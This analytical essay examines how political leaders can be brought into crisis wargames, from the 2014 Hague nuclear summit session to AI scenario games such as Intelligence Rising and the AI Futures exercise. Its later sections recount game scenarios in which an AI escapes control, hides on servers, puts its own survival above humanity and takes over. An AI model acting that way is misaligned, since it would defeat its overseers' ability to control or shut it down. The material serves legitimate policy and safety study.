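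McGrady, who worked on wargames and other defence analysis for more than thirty years, writes in War Room that senior leaders are not inclined to take part in games or to speculate. He bases this on his experience, not on a study.

Testimony from British politicians suggests that the dislike depends more on the job than on the person. Oliver Letwin, who was minister for resilience until 2016, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that he could interest the Ministry of Defence in unlikely disasters at any time, but struggled with other departments, especially the Treasury. Defence ministries routinely plan for things that have not happened, while health and transport ministers have to keep more immediate problems from crowding out such planning.

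Some possibilities are also politically awkward to discuss, because a minister who joins a game about one may appear to expect it. When O'Donnell left office in 2011, he named the break-up of the United Kingdom as a major risk. Ten years later, he did not think anyone had drawn up a contingency plan for it.

Leaders might tolerate more speculation if they had proof that it was useful. In 2020, Curry looked for academic evidence that wargames work for civil emergencies and found none. He considers this one reason senior leaders give them so little time. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy and Malta* reports that governments also lack well-developed ways to evaluate the effects of foresight, the wider practice of studying possible futures.

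In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* (2019), McGrady presents games as being about people. A good game can show leaders what to do and how their "closest friends" would try to stop them. A minister with no patience for scenarios about 2035 may well want to know which colleague would block an AI bill next spring. But many games leave out this kind of politics. McGrady thinks emergency games need to better represent pressure from the media and public opinion, but considers this almost impossible.

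### Rewards that come after the election

Officials who plan only as far as the next election or budget have little reason to rehearse for a disaster that would come later. Downes-Martin considers this short-term focus the second major barrier to using games for civil disasters, after the lack of proof that the games work.

As a minister, Letwin asked colleagues to think about events that would almost certainly not happen while they were in post. They were already under daily pressure over issues that their reputations depended on. Short tenures made the problem worse. O'Donnell recalled nine pensions ministers in five years.

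Policymakers in Finland give similar explanations, typically blaming electoral politics and the pace of social media, according to the political scientists Koskimaa and Rapeli. But Finnish citizens are, on average, fairly concerned about the future, so politicians may overestimate how much voters would punish them for preparing. Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand scholar, interviewed people in four countries about long-term government and found Americans gloomier than Britons, Finns or New Zealanders. "In America, long-term planning is next week's lunch," one told him. These answers concern long-term policy in general, and refusing to spend an afternoon on a game is a much smaller decision than refusing to pay for flood defences.

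Leaders have more reason to take part soon after a disaster. Letwin said that flood defences got more money after "one-in-a-1,000-year" floods had ruined a couple of his Christmases. He urged the committee to act quickly after Covid-19, because people would soon move on to the next thing. Britain has since held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic simulation, in line with recommendations from the Covid inquiry. Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Public Consultation* reports that the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that ministers took part.

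Without a disaster, organisers can rely on people whose careers do not depend on elections. The UK government's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) attributes the success of Canada's foresight unit partly to the involvement of senior officials and a steering committee of deputy ministers. Deputy ministers are Canada's top civil servants and usually remain when the government changes.

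### Playing with the staff first

Downes-Martin's remedy for both barriers starts with the people a leader already trusts:

1. The organiser invites the leader's trusted staff to play. They and any decision-makers who join them form the Blue team, the government's own side.
2. The Red team represents people who could damage the leader in response to the government's performance. In a pandemic game, Red would therefore be voters or political rivals rather than the virus.
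3. Blue tries several courses of action, including doing nothing. The game continues past the leader's usual horizon, so that the staff see what each choice eventually costs the leader.
4. The staff go back and try to persuade the leader to take the danger, and games about it, seriously.

For example, a technology minister's private secretary and political adviser might play out a decision to let companies release powerful models without outside tests. The first year goes well. In the second, criminals use one of the models to shut down a hospital network, and the Red players, playing an opposition spokesperson and a patient's family, demand to know what warnings the minister received. The adviser can then describe this hearing to the minister, who would want to avoid a real one.

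The method suits the obstacles well. Staff can find an afternoon more easily than their minister, they have less to lose by asking basic questions, and their moves do not commit anyone. However, Downes-Martin gives no example of its success, and it could fail in several ways. Staff may hesitate to bring bad news, like the FMC employees who kept quiet about their chief's merger plan. They may also change jobs before they have persuaded anyone. And a minister who expects to leave before the disaster may not care, although Hunt's appearance at the Covid inquiry shows that politicians can be questioned about an earlier post after moving to another.

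A more serious problem is that the game trains staff to protect the minister, which does not always protect the public. The safest course for a minister may be to commission a review and keep a record of having done so. O'Donnell complained that British auditors already concentrate on assigning blame after a crisis instead of preventing the next one. An organiser can reduce this risk by having Blue account for harm to both the public and the minister, and by discussing at the end any choice that helped one but harmed the other.

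### Choosing whom to invite

In War Room, Gilliam argues that the right players are the people who will make the real decisions or their trusted agents. Without them, nobody can assume that the experience will carry over into a crisis. He criticizes how the findings of Event 201 and Clade X, pandemic games with almost no serving American decision-makers, go unused until a disaster and are then cited as proof that the government ignored a warning.

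There is also a good argument for inviting former officials. They have no current policy to defend, so they can say more. Letwin and O'Donnell had both left government when they spoke freely to the Lords about Whitehall's failures. Former officials also remember real crises. James Lacey of Marine Corps University points out, also in War Room, that the leaders who see a country through one crisis have usually retired or died by the next. Some former officials also return to power. Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, played in Event 201 in October 2019 and became US director of national intelligence fifteen months later. But an organiser can't know who will return, and a former minister may remember a department that has since changed.

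Most participants in games on advanced AI have been analysts, former officials and civil servants. The table compares the main alternatives. Its ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and individuals vary a great deal.

| Player | Access | Candour | Power to act on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving leader | Very hard; perhaps an hour or two | Low unless the game is private | Highest |
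| Deputy | Hard, but possible with support from above | Moderate; still has a policy to defend | High within the department |
| Trusted staff | Fairly easy | High if the leader approves of the game | Indirect, through the leader |
| Former minister | Easy | High | Little, unless they return to office |
| Legislator | Moderate | Varies with party and publicity | Can propose laws, budgets and inquiries, but cannot run the response |

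If the game is meant to train people to handle an AI crisis, the organiser should insist on the leader or the deputy, and accept trusted staff as the next best choice. If it is meant to find gaps in a plan, former ministers may do better, provided that someone present can report the findings to government. The casting of Ivy League suggests a useful combination, in which a former minister plays the leader and the serving leader's own staff act as advisers, so that the staff get practice without the leader revealing anything.

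A leader's presence doesn't guarantee a worthwhile game. Brynen warns of leaders who only want to say they held a wargame, or who use one to confirm what they already believe, which he calls "gamewashing". An organiser may get more from such a leader's deputy.

### How AI changes the obstacles

Leaders probably fear looking ignorant about AI more than about most subjects. A finance minister in a banking game can draw on years of arguments about banks. Few ministers have comparable experience with AI models, and what they learned at a briefing a year ago may already be wrong.

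Lobbying makes it harder to choose the players. Many of the people who know the most about the leading models work for the companies that a minister might restrict. In the American tabletop exercise on AI security in 2024, companies and officials shared an interest in stopping an attack. Their interests would conflict in a game about blocking a model's release, and a company's representative would learn before the real decision which arguments persuaded the minister. The organiser can ask the company for technical facts beforehand and give its role to someone with no stake in the company.

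Because of rivalry with China, ministers who have never had to worry about revealing their position in a game now do. A trade minister who relaxes AI chip controls in a game in return for a promise from Beijing has revealed something Chinese negotiators would like to know. Here too, ministers can avoid this by having a stand-in play their role or by playing China themselves.

The dislike of speculation has weakened. Heads of government and ministers have met at international AI summits since November 2023, when Britain held the first at Bletchley Park, and a minister can now discuss an AI emergency without seeming eccentric. Foresight specialists have also moved into AI posts. James Ancell, a former head of futures and foresight at the Cabinet Office, became a deputy director for AI integration in Britain's technology department, according to Hashemi's *How to get government to think long-term*.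 The electoral obstacle is also smaller when new models appear every few months, because ministers can't assume that problems will arise only after they leave office.

Ministers may have even less time for rehearsals as real decisions about AI take up more of their hours. After the Ebola epidemic, Letwin assigned about three officials to watch the world for new diseases. He strongly suspects that the government later moved them to planning for a no-deal Brexit, which was more urgent.

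## Fitting the format to heads of government and ministers

Despite these obstacles, sitting heads of government and ministers have taken part in several games since 2014, mostly in short sessions at meetings they were already attending. Organisers made the sessions easier for leaders to accept by limiting what they had to do and how much of it others could see. Those limits also reduced what anyone could learn from the results.

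### The dirty-bomb game in The Hague

President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to keep nuclear material out of terrorists' hands. The Dutch hosts of the third summit, held in The Hague on 24 and 25 March 2014, included a game but called it a "scenario-based policy discussion". Less than two weeks earlier, at an event transcribed in NTI's *Future of Global Nuclear Security Policy Summit*, Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, had described it more frankly as "what amounts to a leader's exercise".

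The leaders watched four films of three minutes each, according to NBC News' *When War Games Meets a Model UN* (2014). In the first, an actor playing the head of each leader's intelligence service described a terrorist network that wanted to attack the international financial system with a nuclear device. In the next two, they learned that the network had stolen radioactive material from a country that guarded it poorly. The terrorists could combine the material with ordinary explosives to make a dirty bomb, which scatters radiation, but they lacked the highly enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb. In the last film, governments stopped the terrorists before they had built a dirty bomb.

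After each film, the leaders answered multiple-choice questions on touch screens while a clock ran. They then saw the anonymous results and discussed them as a group. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a report in Britain's Telegraph, quoted a diplomat as saying the questions included whether to inform the public and whether to work with other countries or act alone.

Sherwood-Randall told NBC News that any of the answers could be correct, depending on a country's size and history. But a British official quoted in The Independent's *War games in The Hague* said the leaders "took the right decisions to ensure a happy ending". Their votes could have determined the ending only if the hosts had another film in which the terrorists succeeded, and none of the officials who described the session mentioned one. If there was only one ending, the session was a structured discussion rather than a strategic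 game.

Fox News (2014) repeated the Telegraph's claim that Angela Merkel thought a game inappropriate at such a high-level meeting, and that Obama, who had helped plan the session, overrode her. The story depends on that one newspaper report, though The Independent also mentioned reports that some unnamed leaders had grumbled. Obama's enthusiasm is better documented. He told the other leaders that the United States often ran such drills, and that they had helped Boston's emergency services respond quickly to the 2013 marathon bombing.

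Accounts differ on whether the leaders had help. The Telegraph's diplomat said they had to answer "on their own, in real time". But three weeks later the Dutch government told parliament in a letter that their delegations had advised them (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2014). The Dutch version is more likely, because Sherwood-Randall was at Obama's side during the game. The votes therefore show more about how leaders decide with advisers present, as they would in a real crisis, than about their own instincts.

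American officials wanted to give the leaders a "scare you to death" shock, the NZ Herald reported. They also wanted to persuade more countries to run drills and to get governments to keep better track of radioactive material, including material in hospitals. According to the Dutch government, many leaders said during the discussion that countries needed procedures for such an event, and many praised the session afterwards. A summit spokesman said that leaders had been doubtful about taking part without their civil servants but were more enthusiastic by the end.

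### How many leaders played

Fifty-three countries were invited to the summit, but NBC News reported that 53 world leaders were there, and The Independent reported 53 heads of state. In February the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs had told parliament that the venue had room for 58 leaders, including those of four international organisations.

According to the Dutch government's letter after the summit, fourteen countries sent ministers and two sent senior officials. That leaves 37 countries represented by a head of state or government. The letter gives the number of top-level participants as 42, including the heads of international organisations. The other five were probably the heads of the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Interpol, and the two EU presidents.

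These figures cover the whole summit, so at most 37 heads of state and government played. According to the letter, all the leaders took an active part, but it doesn't list who was in the room. Even a somewhat lower number would be striking, given how rarely Cold War presidents played in nuclear exercises.

### Obama's session in Washington

Obama held another scenario session at the final summit, in Washington on 1 April 2016. That morning the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, called the session in The Hague a "valuable experience" and predicted the new one would be just as successful, according to transcripts from the Obama administration (2016). Obama chaired the afternoon session and asked the press to leave before it began. He then showed a film about the chaos after a dirty bomb explodes in a city, the Center for Public Integrity reported.

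The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Attends Scenario-Based Policy Discussion and Closing Session* (2016) describes the leaders watching the film and then making remarks, but does not mention a vote. Xi, China's president, proposed stricter control of nuclear materials, action against terrorists' use of the internet and their finances, faster emergency response and better laws. He could have made the same speech without seeing the film, and it did not reveal what he would do if the bomb went off in Shanghai. In The Hague, the questions on the screen had made it harder for leaders to rely on prepared statements.

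Xi's attendance shows that a Chinese president will join a scenario discussion chaired by an American president, at least when terrorists are the enemy. Russia's president was absent, as Moscow had refused to take part in the summit as its relations with Washington worsened (Sethi, 2020, *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*). Obama said that most of the world's nuclear material was in American and Russian hands (The Week, 2016, *A fissile world*), so the session lacked one of the two most important players.

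### EU defence ministers under cyberattack

On 7 September 2017, EU defence ministers took part in EU CYBRID 2017, the first cyber exercise for ministers at EU level. Estonia, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, organised it with the European Defence Agency. In the scenario, a series of cyberattacks on an EU-led military operation affected its headquarters in Rome and its ships, according to the agency's *First cyber exercise at EU ministerial level focuses on strategic decision-making* (2017). The countries and organisations in the scenario were fictitious. The organisers did not expect ministers to solve technical problems, which they left to related exercises such as EU PACE 2017.

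In Defense One's *‘Cyber Defense Is Very Much About Political Decisions’* (2017), Estonia's defence minister, Jüri Luik, described how the game unfolded. At first, the ministers could not tell whether someone had attacked a few personal computers or the trouble was more serious. More systems then failed, until the headquarters could no longer contact its ships in the Mediterranean. The ministers had to make a decision at each stage. An early question was whether the host country or the EU had the right to shoot down a drone over an EU installation. By the end, they had to work out how to ask NATO for help.

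These questions suited ministers because they were more about ministers' authority than about computers, which few ministers understand. They also exposed problems. Luik said governments had no agreed scale for judging how serious a cyberattack was. If hackers attacked a government building, officials would want to warn power stations and factories, but the information would be classified and it was unclear whom to call. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said the exercise had shown how hard it was to give the public the right information.

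It is harder to establish what the exercise led to. The Irish government said that day that lessons from the exercise would help develop EU policy on cyber and hybrid defence, according to MerrionStreet's *Minister Kehoe attends meeting of EU Defence Ministers* (2017), but this was a statement of intent. EU PACE 2017 did not result from the ministers' game, since the organisers had already mentioned it in their announcement.

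### A cabinet that rehearses regularly

A government can also run an exercise for its own ministers, which avoids the diplomacy of an international game. Estonia's Government Office regularly holds crisis exercises for the cabinet, according to the newspaper Postimees. One, held on a Thursday morning when Kaja Kallas was prime minister, simulated an enemy preparing a limited attack on Estonia. The enemy had moved more troops to the border, and cyberattacks, border violations and hostile propaganda had increased.

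The ministers reported on how ready their departments were and discussed how they would work together and with other countries. They also heard about the advice the public would receive and the laws that would apply at the start of a crisis. As Postimees describes it, this was closer to a structured discussion than a game with an opponent. It is no less useful for finding a department that has no plan, but it would reveal less about how the cabinet would react to an unexpected move.

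The previous exercise, in the autumn, dealt with energy. Because Estonia's cabinet already expects to hold exercises, officials could introduce an AI crisis by changing the subject of the next one. Officials elsewhere would first have to persuade ministers to hold an exercise at all. Estonia may be unusually receptive because it borders Russia and suffered a serious cyberattack in 2007, so governments with no comparable experience may find regular exercises harder to establish.

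### What the design choices cost

The films in The Hague lasted 12 minutes in total, so most of a leaders' session is likely to be discussion. If all 53 delegations had spoken for two minutes after every film, the discussion would have taken more than seven hours. Voting let everyone answer within a few minutes, even if only some spoke. A short session, like a seminar game, has room for only a few decisions. RAND allows two hours for its AGI games.

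A short session for leaders can also depend on a lot of work by others. In February 2014, a month before the summit, 250 government experts from 50 countries spent three days in Maastricht on @tomic2014, an exercise about the threat of a nuclear or radiological attack. They worked on subjects including forensics, communication and crisis management. This division of labour is sensible because officials need to practise the details, while leaders need to practise the political choices. However, staff who know a scenario well can prepare their leader's answers.

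Reuters' *At summit, US and Russia agree on nuclear terrorism threat* (2014) described the game in The Hague as a surprise from the hosts, though Sherwood-Randall had already discussed it in public. An organiser who wants honest reactions could announce the subject in advance and keep the questions secret. Some leaders would probably refuse to play on those terms, especially if rivals were in the room.

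Anonymous voting reduces that risk. Press reports from The Hague named Merkel as reluctant and Obama as keen, but did not reveal how either had voted. The drawback is that leaders explain their choices only if they volunteer to. Leaders also have to trust the host, whose computers collect the answers. In a game about AI, a Chinese leader might well suspect that an American host was recording who had chosen what, so a neutral organisation should run the voting.

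Excluding the press, as Obama did in 2016, makes it easier to speak freely, but the public then hears about the session mainly from people who have reason to call it a success. An organiser can publish the questions and the combined results afterwards without naming anyone.

Attaching a game to a meeting solves the problem of getting leaders into one place. EU CYBRID was one item at an informal meeting where ministers also discussed the Sahel and the Horn of Africa. Sherwood-Randall said that meetings between leaders push slow bureaucracies to act, because officials want their bosses to look good in front of other leaders. The pressure to look good may also keep a leader from walking out of a game that everyone else is playing.

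But the meeting also determines who plays. A host can't leave out a country that has little to do with the problem, or include one that stays away, as Russia did in 2016. The host also has little chance to run the game again with different players. If the aim is to study how a few powerful governments would respond to one another, a separate game with five or six delegations would work better, although it would be harder to arrange. Finance ministers and central bank governors have rehearsed the failure of a large bank, and that is a better model for such a game than a summit of 53 countries.

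### What fixed options hide

Multiple-choice questions keep leaders from proposing something illegal or absurd, because officials write all the answers beforehand. Leaders also don't need to know technical terms, and they can't fail if every option is defensible, as Sherwood-Randall said of those in The Hague.

Limiting leaders to a fixed list of options makes their answers much less useful to an analyst. Suppose that an AI model has helped criminals shut down hospitals in three countries, and 40 leaders have to choose their first step: order the company to withdraw the model, ask it to add safeguards, consult their allies or wait for more evidence. If 22 choose to consult their allies, the analyst still doesn't know which allies they would call or what they would ask for. Some may have chosen this option because they have a plan to discuss, and others because it sounded safe.

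Fixed options also prevent leaders from suggesting anything the organiser has not thought of. One leader might have wanted to send engineers to the hospitals and deal with the company later. Another might have offered a rival government information in return for help in finding the criminals. A multiple-choice game therefore loses much of the advantage Schelling saw in games, unless leaders can raise such ideas in the discussion.

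An organiser can easily recover some of the missing information. Before showing the options, the facilitator could give the leaders one minute to write down anonymously what they would do first. Comparing these notes with the votes would show how much the options had shaped the answers. A second vote after the discussion would show whether anyone had changed their mind.

Anonymity could also help with questions that leaders would rather not answer in public. An organiser could ask leaders whether they know if they have the legal power to order a company to withdraw a model, and which official would call them first. If 30 of 40 leaders answered no, every delegation would learn that the problem was common without any leader having to admit to it publicly. These questions would probably be more useful than asking leaders what they would do, because officials can fill a gap in a plan more easily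 than they can interpret a vote.

The leaders' staff could play a longer version of the same scenario on another day, making their own moves instead of choosing from a list of options. Staff are imperfect stand-ins for the leaders, but an analyst could follow their reasoning and see how each move affected the next.

### Whether playing changed policy

These events show that leaders will play when a session is short and private, makes few technical demands and is part of a meeting they already plan to attend. The evidence that playing affected their policies is much weaker.

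Amandeep Gill, India's negotiator for the summits, makes the strongest claim for the session in The Hague. In *The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague*, Gill (2020) concluded that the session strengthened leaders' emotional connection with the issue and, as a result, learning across their governments. Sethi, who reviewed Gill's book, counted the game among three innovations of the summits that stood out. Gill was well placed to see what changed in the negotiations, but neither writer identifies a decision that a leader made because of the game.

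At the summit, thirty-five countries promised to put the IAEA's security guidelines into national law and to invite regular inspections by outside experts. The game may have made some leaders more comfortable with this promise, but it can't have been the origin of the idea, because the Dutch negotiator, Piet de Klerk, had already described plans for the initiative in an October 2013 interview with Davenport and Horner (2013), *Securing the 2014 Summit*.

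Before the summit in The Hague, De Klerk said it would be hard to argue that very specific things had changed because of leaders' agreements at the first two, though he thought leaders' attendance had made governments check their security measures more carefully. If the effect of a two-day summit is that hard to trace, we can't expect to isolate the effect of one session.

The game in The Hague most clearly influenced the use of scenarios. The Dutch government reported that several countries, including the United States and Britain, were interested in the summit's new formats, including its interactive discussions, and Obama held his own session two years later. According to Brookings, the plan that leaders endorsed in 2016 for the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership of governments, also emphasised scenario-based discussions. This was progress towards the American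 aim of getting more countries to rehearse, though discussions among partner states are not the same as national drills. A better measure would have been how many governments ran their first drill in the year after the summit. The hosts could have found this out by asking all 53.

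## Writing an AI scenario that officials will accept

The leaders in The Hague already accepted that terrorists might steal radioactive material, so they did not have to believe anything unusual. A game about advanced AI requires more of ministers, who may have to accept that a machine can do most office work, that it has escaped from the company that built it, or that China has a stolen copy. A minister who rejects one of these premises can dismiss everything that follows from it.

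Officials have disagreed about such premises even within the White House. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began a series of meetings to prepare for AGI, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Officials from the defence, state, energy and commerce departments met science and intelligence officials in the Situation Room, where they played out American and Chinese moves against each other. By 2025 a new administration was in office, and Dean Ball, who had just left it after working on its AI policy, told TIME that most of its members thought rapid self-improvement by AI was overblown and unlikely to happen. A scenario that depended on rapid self-improvement might have suited Sullivan's meetings, but many officials in the new administration would have rejected it.

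### What the designer has to decide

A designer has to choose how much time the game covers. RAND's Day After games put players in a single crisis. Ministers are used to crises, and in these games they only need to accept the events of one bad week. In a game that covers several years, they can also see how an early move can hurt them later. In a session of Intelligence Rising that TIME watched in Paris, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. Players in a single-crisis game would probably not have seen that connection.

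Every extra year a scenario covers requires more assumptions. If a minister gives each of five developments an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, there is only about a 33% chance that all five will happen. A designer who has worked on the scenario for months may no longer notice how unlikely it sounds.

A near date makes the problem feel like the players' own, because they expect to be in office when it arrives. It also lets them check the designer's forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the forecasting nonprofit's exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because they think it is the last point at which their forecast is close to robust. Anyone who plays in December 2026 can compare the opening with the news. A designer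 who doesn't want to risk being visibly wrong about the date can start from a condition instead, such as "six months after the first model that can replace a team of programmers". Setting the game in 2035 would also reduce that risk, but ministers could then leave the problem to their successors.

The scenario also has to state what the AI can do, and "AGI has arrived" is too vague. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, reports that players' advice in one RAND scenario depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. A designer can avoid much of this confusion, and leave players more time to discuss policy, by listing tasks the AI can and can't do. For example, it can break into a hospital's network in an afternoon and do the work of 500 programmers, but it can't run a factory.

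Ministers will trust such a list more if it comes from someone other than the designer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes games for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The organisers based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, so an official who doubted a premise could check it there. But such a review describes what experts knew when they wrote it, and AI models may have improved a good deal by the time officials play the game.

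In most AI games, the facilitator also has to judge what happens when players try something the scenario does not cover, with little time to think. One player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies but felt limited by the facilitator's quick, improvised decisions.

Sometimes the players themselves decide the outcome. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington whose players included former officials. After an AI went rogue, they took a few months to shut it down internationally and unplug all the servers. By then, a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, so they had lost. A minister could fairly ask how they knew. The designer can reduce this problem by asking outside specialists to settle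 the most likely technical questions in writing before play, so that the facilitator mostly has to judge political reactions.

The last choice is whether to use real names. Players already know a lot about the United States and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and they bring that knowledge to the game. But if a minister shuts down a real company in a game and the news leaks, the company's share price may fall. *No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, has an invented president, a television comedian named Chuck Branner who promises to replace every government employee with AI. Officials can criticise Branner without criticising their own president, although some will find the premise too silly to take seriously. For most cabinets, using real countries and invented companies would be a sensible compromise. Officials need to know how the Chinese government has behaved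 in the past, but they can learn what matters about a fictional company from a one-page description.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising covers a race over several years and uses real names. It began as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. A seed grant helped Shahar Avin of Cambridge start a wider collaboration, and researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed the design, according to CSER.

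*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, explains one version of the rules. Each team plays the United States, China, Alphabet or the Chinese technology company Tencent. It has four powers, namely hard power (mainly military force), soft power, cyber power and a budget. It also has a number of AI researchers, called talent. The game has four to six rounds of about half an hour, and a round works like this:

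1. The team discusses its strategy in private. It may also negotiate with other teams.
2. It chooses two actions, at least one of which must be public. A government might use soft power to pass a law, while a company might secretly use cyber power to hack a rival.
3. It assigns all its researchers, either to basic AI technologies or to products and capabilities that use them.
4. The game master rolls dice to decide which actions succeed, and then describes the consequences for the world.

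Research makes a team stronger in other ways. A general language model adds one unit of talent, a text-completion product adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. A team that falls behind in research therefore tends to fall behind in everything else.

Each die succeeds on a five or a six, a one in three chance. If an action needs only one success, rolling two dice gives it a 56% chance and rolling four gives it 80%. The game master therefore greatly influences the story by deciding how many dice to roll, and players who want to judge the result should ask how the game master chooses that number.

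A team wins by safely developing a transformative technology, either AGI or a large collection of specialised AI services with a comparable combined effect. It can also win by raising one of its powers three points above the next highest and holding that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

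The 12 players in the Paris game were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Research breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team spent anything on safety research that turn. One team eventually released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

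In a 2025 paper in the journal *Futures*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had facilitated Intelligence Rising, covering 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024.

The facilitators reported that companies generally ended up in a race. The companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the front-runner from deploying its AI, Axios reported, and the facilitators had grown more concerned about this over the years. They also expected misinformation and bias to cause trouble well before AI became extremely powerful. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State told Axios that the race depended heavily on who held power in the United States, and that safety sometimes remained a priority if players treated it as part of national security.

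For a minister, the most useful of these observations is the difference between what companies told governments and what they did. It raises the practical question of how officials would find out if a company had cut its safety work. That question is worth asking even if the players predicted AI progress incorrectly.

The researchers admit that their findings depend on the facilitators' recollections and on who happened to play. A facilitator who expects a race will probably remember the races best, and many of the facilitators had helped design the game. Groups of researchers and former officials may also compete more, or less, than a real cabinet and board of directors would. Recordings of the games, coded by someone who did not know what the designers expected, would be much better evidence.

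Intelligence Rising also takes longer than most ministers will accept. A shortened version lasts about three hours, and Gruetzemacher said attempts to shorten it further had not worked. People who play online tend to lose interest or answer emails. But the player who complained about improvised decisions thought a different AI game, which lasted 90 minutes, had taught about as much as the AI Futures exercise, which lasted more than six hours. That is one person's impression, but it suggests a short game may be good enough for some purposes.

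### Tsunami and the AI Futures exercise

RAND designed Tsunami to explore how AGI would affect relations between countries. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a game about national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. In Intelligence Rising, a team wins by safely building AGI. Tsunami also requires countries to use it, so the game has more to offer an employment or finance minister, whose hardest decisions may come after AGI is built. RAND presents Tsunami as a source of insight into how leaders decide, but unless real leaders play, it mainly shows what other people think leaders would do.

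The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times. A session works for 8 to 14 people and, by the project's account, takes four hours. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

Steven Adler described one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Two played the American president and chief of staff, one represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, the project's published forecast. Adler rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity.

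Rolling dice to determine the AI's values is a good way to handle a question on which experts disagree. A minister who thinks AI will probably do what its makers want can still take part, because the dice may produce that result. But the designers choose what each roll means, so they still decide how likely the AI is to be dangerous.

A sceptic will find the speed of progress harder to accept, because it comes from the forecast, not the dice. Most sessions end with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. That result is very little evidence of how likely superintelligence really is, since the designers assumed that AI would improve very quickly. The project also reports that every session includes cyberattacks, that China sometimes invades Taiwan and that a few sessions have ended in a third world war. Officials can learn more from these events, because the players caused them.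 Even so, people who believe superintelligence is months away will take risks they would otherwise avoid.

### Whether designers write their conclusions into the rules

TIME reported that the researchers behind Intelligence Rising expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and think it is highly likely to be dangerous. The game's rules build in this view, so if the view is wrong, the players' stories will have little to do with reality. The researchers readily admit that the game is a flawed tool for predicting the future.

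In the version with four teams, players are told that a team can win by becoming much more powerful than the others, so the fact that they race is weak evidence that real governments would. The rules also give players reasons for caution, since everyone loses if an AI is unsafe or stability collapses. The designers could test how much the rules matter by removing the option to win through dominance and running the game another ten times. If the teams still raced, the finding would be much more convincing.

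Designers may also want players to reach a particular conclusion. Gruetzemacher told TIME that players should leave with a "more visceral sense" of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong. Gruetzemacher also told Axios that it would be great to help the Trump administration realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. That may well be true, but an official from that administration who read the interview would know the intended lesson before playing, and might reasonably decline.

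Funding raises a similar suspicion. Philanthropic gifts help pay for Tsunami. The AI Futures Project accepts donations, and its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage a venture fund and foundation concerned with AI and co-founded a research nonprofit on AI safety. These connections don't show that anyone changed a rule to please a donor. Bias is more likely to come from who writes the games. People who aren't worried about AGI rarely spend months writing a game about it, and few donors would pay them to, so officials mostly see games by people who are worried.

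Designers can answer this objection in several ways, one of which is to publish the rules. The players' briefing for Intelligence Rising explains how a team wins, so anyone can see that the game rewards dominance. Lux Capital offers a kit for its game, and the AI Futures Project invites others to run its exercise. A government could ask its own analysts to run either one and change what they disagree with. But a minister can't learn from published rules how a facilitator will respond to an unusual move.

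It also helps to use several designers with different interests, such as a venture capital firm and an AI safety nonprofit. If players in both designers' games found that nobody had the legal power to shut down a data centre, a minister could be fairly confident that the legal gap was real. Agreement about how AI will develop would be less convincing, because the designers may have read the same forecasts.

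When officials doubt a scenario's assumptions, the most informative response is to change those assumptions. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario called Plateau, in which AI reaches technical limits and remains useful only for narrow work. In it, models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026 and investment in the United States stalls. Actual progress in 2026 has already contradicted that part, so a designer would need to move the plateau to a later date. A designer could still use it to test a proposed law. If the law helps in a world where AI keeps improving quickly and does little harm in one where it stalls, a minister doesn't need to decide which forecast to believe.

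Players of the AI Futures exercise have tried other changes. In one version, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the competent and worried government, but it had too few chips and too little influence to get others to agree, and the AIs won easily. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which government wants a pause. But AI could still become powerful enough to take over in both versions, so neither would persuade an official who doubts that it can. For that official, the designers would need a version in which AI turns out to be much weaker than everyone feared, so that players can see what they would lose by pausing needlessly.

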